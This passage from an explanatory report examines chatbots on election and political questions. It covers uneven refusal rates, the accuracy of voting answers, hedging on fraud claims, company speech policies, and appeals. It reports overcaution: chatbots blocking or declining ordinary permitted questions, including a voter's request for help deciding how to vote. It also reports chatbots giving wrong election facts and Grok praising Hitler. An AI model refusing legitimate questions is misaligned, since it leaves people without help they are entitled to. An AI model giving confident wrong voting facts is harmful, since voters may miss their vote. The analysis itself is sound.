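Blocking proved hard to apply evenly. Microsoft's Copilot blocked 96% of questions about the American election in English but only 20% in German. Three months later, it blocked 30% of English questions about the European election, down from 90%, and Microsoft gave little explanation for the drop.

By September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had begun to "open up" to questions about the midterms, according to *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026). The best evidence on the quality of such answers comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), which tested six models in June 2026 on practical questions about voting in ten states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, and another 16% were correct but left out something useful. The remaining 12% or so were wrong or out of date, and could have kept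 someone from voting. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

A blanket refusal would therefore have removed about six complete answers for every seriously misleading one. But a misleading answer does more harm than a missing one, because someone who gets a confident wrong deadline may never check it, while someone who gets a refusal can still look at the state's website. The ten states had recently changed or disputed rules, so chatbots probably do better elsewhere. A direct answer with a link to the election office gives the voter most of the protection of a refusal and much more help. Spanish speakers need that link most, because only 55% of answers in Spanish were accurate and complete.

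De la Fuente and colleagues also found that models often answered questions about voting rules definitively and without a warning, even when the rules depended on circumstances or had just changed. But when users repeated false or misleading claims about election fraud, Muse Spark took no clear position 22% of the time and Gemini 18%, compared with at most 4% for any other model. Some of this hedging may have been justified. For example, only one model rebutted a question on "ballot harvesting" (gathering up other people's ballots) in North Carolina, but officials there really did throw out a 2018 congressional result because someone had handled absentee ballots illegally. Overall, the models still refuted 91% of the claims in English, so models that were allowed to answer did not simply repeat what users believed.

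Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that four chatbots made a factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Some of that rise may come from chatbots answering questions they would previously have refused. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots have since done "surprisingly well" on 30 newer false narratives from Russia, China and Iran.

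Unlike questions about how to vote, the question of whom to vote for has no right answer that an official source can supply. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first declined. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that other voters received recommendations. Claude could have described each candidate's positions without choosing one, which would have helped her more than a refusal and steered her less than a recommendation.

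### Do balanced answers teach people less?

Researchers know much more about whether people like balanced answers than about whether people learn from them. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study praised balanced answers as clear and concise less often than ordinary ones, which suggests some loss. But answers could also teach people by including an argument they hadn't considered. After reading Gemini's ordinary answer on the minimum wage, one participant wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before." In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of an experimental voting-advice chatbot largely reported learning more about politics. However, they were judging their own learning, and the study didn't compare the chatbot with a one-sided one.

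A proper test would randomly give people a one-sided, balanced or heavily hedged answer, then ask them factual questions and have them state the best argument for each side. People given balanced answers would probably state the arguments best. Those given hedged answers might do worst on the facts, because they would have to work out which doubts are real. Until someone runs such a test, developers can't tell how much readers' understanding suffers when they train a model to sound more neutral.

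### When restriction is justified

The case for restriction is strongest when a mistake harms someone other than the user. A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime never agreed to the conversation. If a wrong answer leads someone to lose their vote, a correction after the polls close can't restore it. Dai and colleagues recall that Facebook's failure to moderate posts contributed to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Chatbots add the risk that one person can easily produce hateful or false posts in bulk.

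FIRE accepts that the law should punish people who use AI for fraud or harassment. It objects to blocking speech before anyone has created it, and to banning chatbots from discussing controversial subjects. This position protects a historian who needs a chatbot to explain Nazi propaganda. It works less well for election falsehoods, because prosecuting a fraudster after the election doesn't help someone who has already missed the vote.

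Kazaryan (2026), in *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission*, adds that readers have a right to receive speech. She quotes a Supreme Court justice's warning about "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". That right limits governments and doesn't oblige a company to answer anything. But when a government gets an answer removed, readers lose the chance to receive it, and most of them never complained about it.

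Americans worry about both dangers. In a poll reported in FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same share were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating it.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights offers a way to decide particular cases. It requires a restriction on speech to follow a clear published rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting someone's reputation, and restrict no more than necessary. The covenant binds states, but Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues use it to judge companies' policies. By this standard, ChatGPT's block on the name David Mayer may have had a legitimate aim, but OpenAI had published no rule behind it and the block was much too broad.

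Most companies' written policies also fall short. Seven of the eight companies had rules on hate speech, but none explained which legitimate aim the rules served. Only the French company Mistral listed precisely which groups it protected. DeepSeek forbade anything "offensive" or "vulgar", which could cover much ordinary political argument. Users can't predict what such a rule forbids, and a company can stretch it to cover whatever an official complains about.

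xAI had no hate-speech rules at all, and Grok came first in Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' ranking. That was three months after Grok had praised Hitler under loosened instructions. The ranking rewards openness, and the requests behind it were all lawful, so it is a good guide to over-moderation and a poor one to under-moderation.

### Defaults, settings and appeals

Companies could give everyone the same political defaults, let users choose their own, or let people appeal against particular decisions.

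A single global default is the easiest to check, since outsiders can test it once and know roughly what everyone gets. It would also prevent gaps like the one between Copilot's English and German users. The objection is that it gives governments a single thing to take control of. Lawfare argues that regulators will probably try to amend documents like Anthropic's constitution, the published values it trains Claude on, because those documents demonstrably shape what the model does. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) mentions a former FTC lawyer who sarcastically asked the agency to publish a quarterly "schedule of values" for companies to follow. The Oversight Board's results suggest that a default can also spread restrictive countries' rules even when no government asks for this.

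Hall suggested to Harrison that companies could offer models with different political outlooks. No company would then dictate values to everyone, and users would feel less coerced. Hall acknowledged that people might choose a chatbot that only tells them what they already believe. This concern is reasonable, since most liberals and most conservatives in He, Horne and Nevo's experiment chose the fact-checker on their own side. A developer could limit the damage by letting settings change which values an answer emphasises but not its facts. A conservative setting might put the case for voter ID first, but it would not change the answer that Biden won in 2020. People would still argue about what counts as fact and what counts as emphasis, but they would at least know that they had chosen the emphasis.

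Appeals let a developer correct its mistakes without changing the rules for everyone. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that several companies allow users to appeal account suspensions, but this doesn't help someone whose question the chatbot refused. Both the person an answer describes and the user who lost access to it should be able to appeal, because they notice different errors.

People can't appeal against something they don't know happened. In the filtering example, if one in a hundred of the users who lost a fair answer appealed, reviewers would see about 100 cases and miss the other 9,900. Organised groups would probably appeal far more often than ordinary users, so the corrections could introduce a new slant. And because a chatbot writes each answer afresh, winning an appeal doesn't guarantee a better answer next time.

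The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has blocked or altered an answer, and to name the restriction and the country behind it. It also wants them to publish their responses to government requests. Meta began giving users specific reasons for removing their posts in 2024, after the board recommended it. Chatbot developers would find this harder, because when a model has learned a refusal from its training text, there is no rule to cite. They could still give reasons for restrictions imposed by filters and system prompts, which they write themselves. A user who saw "blocked at the request of a government" would know to look elsewhere.
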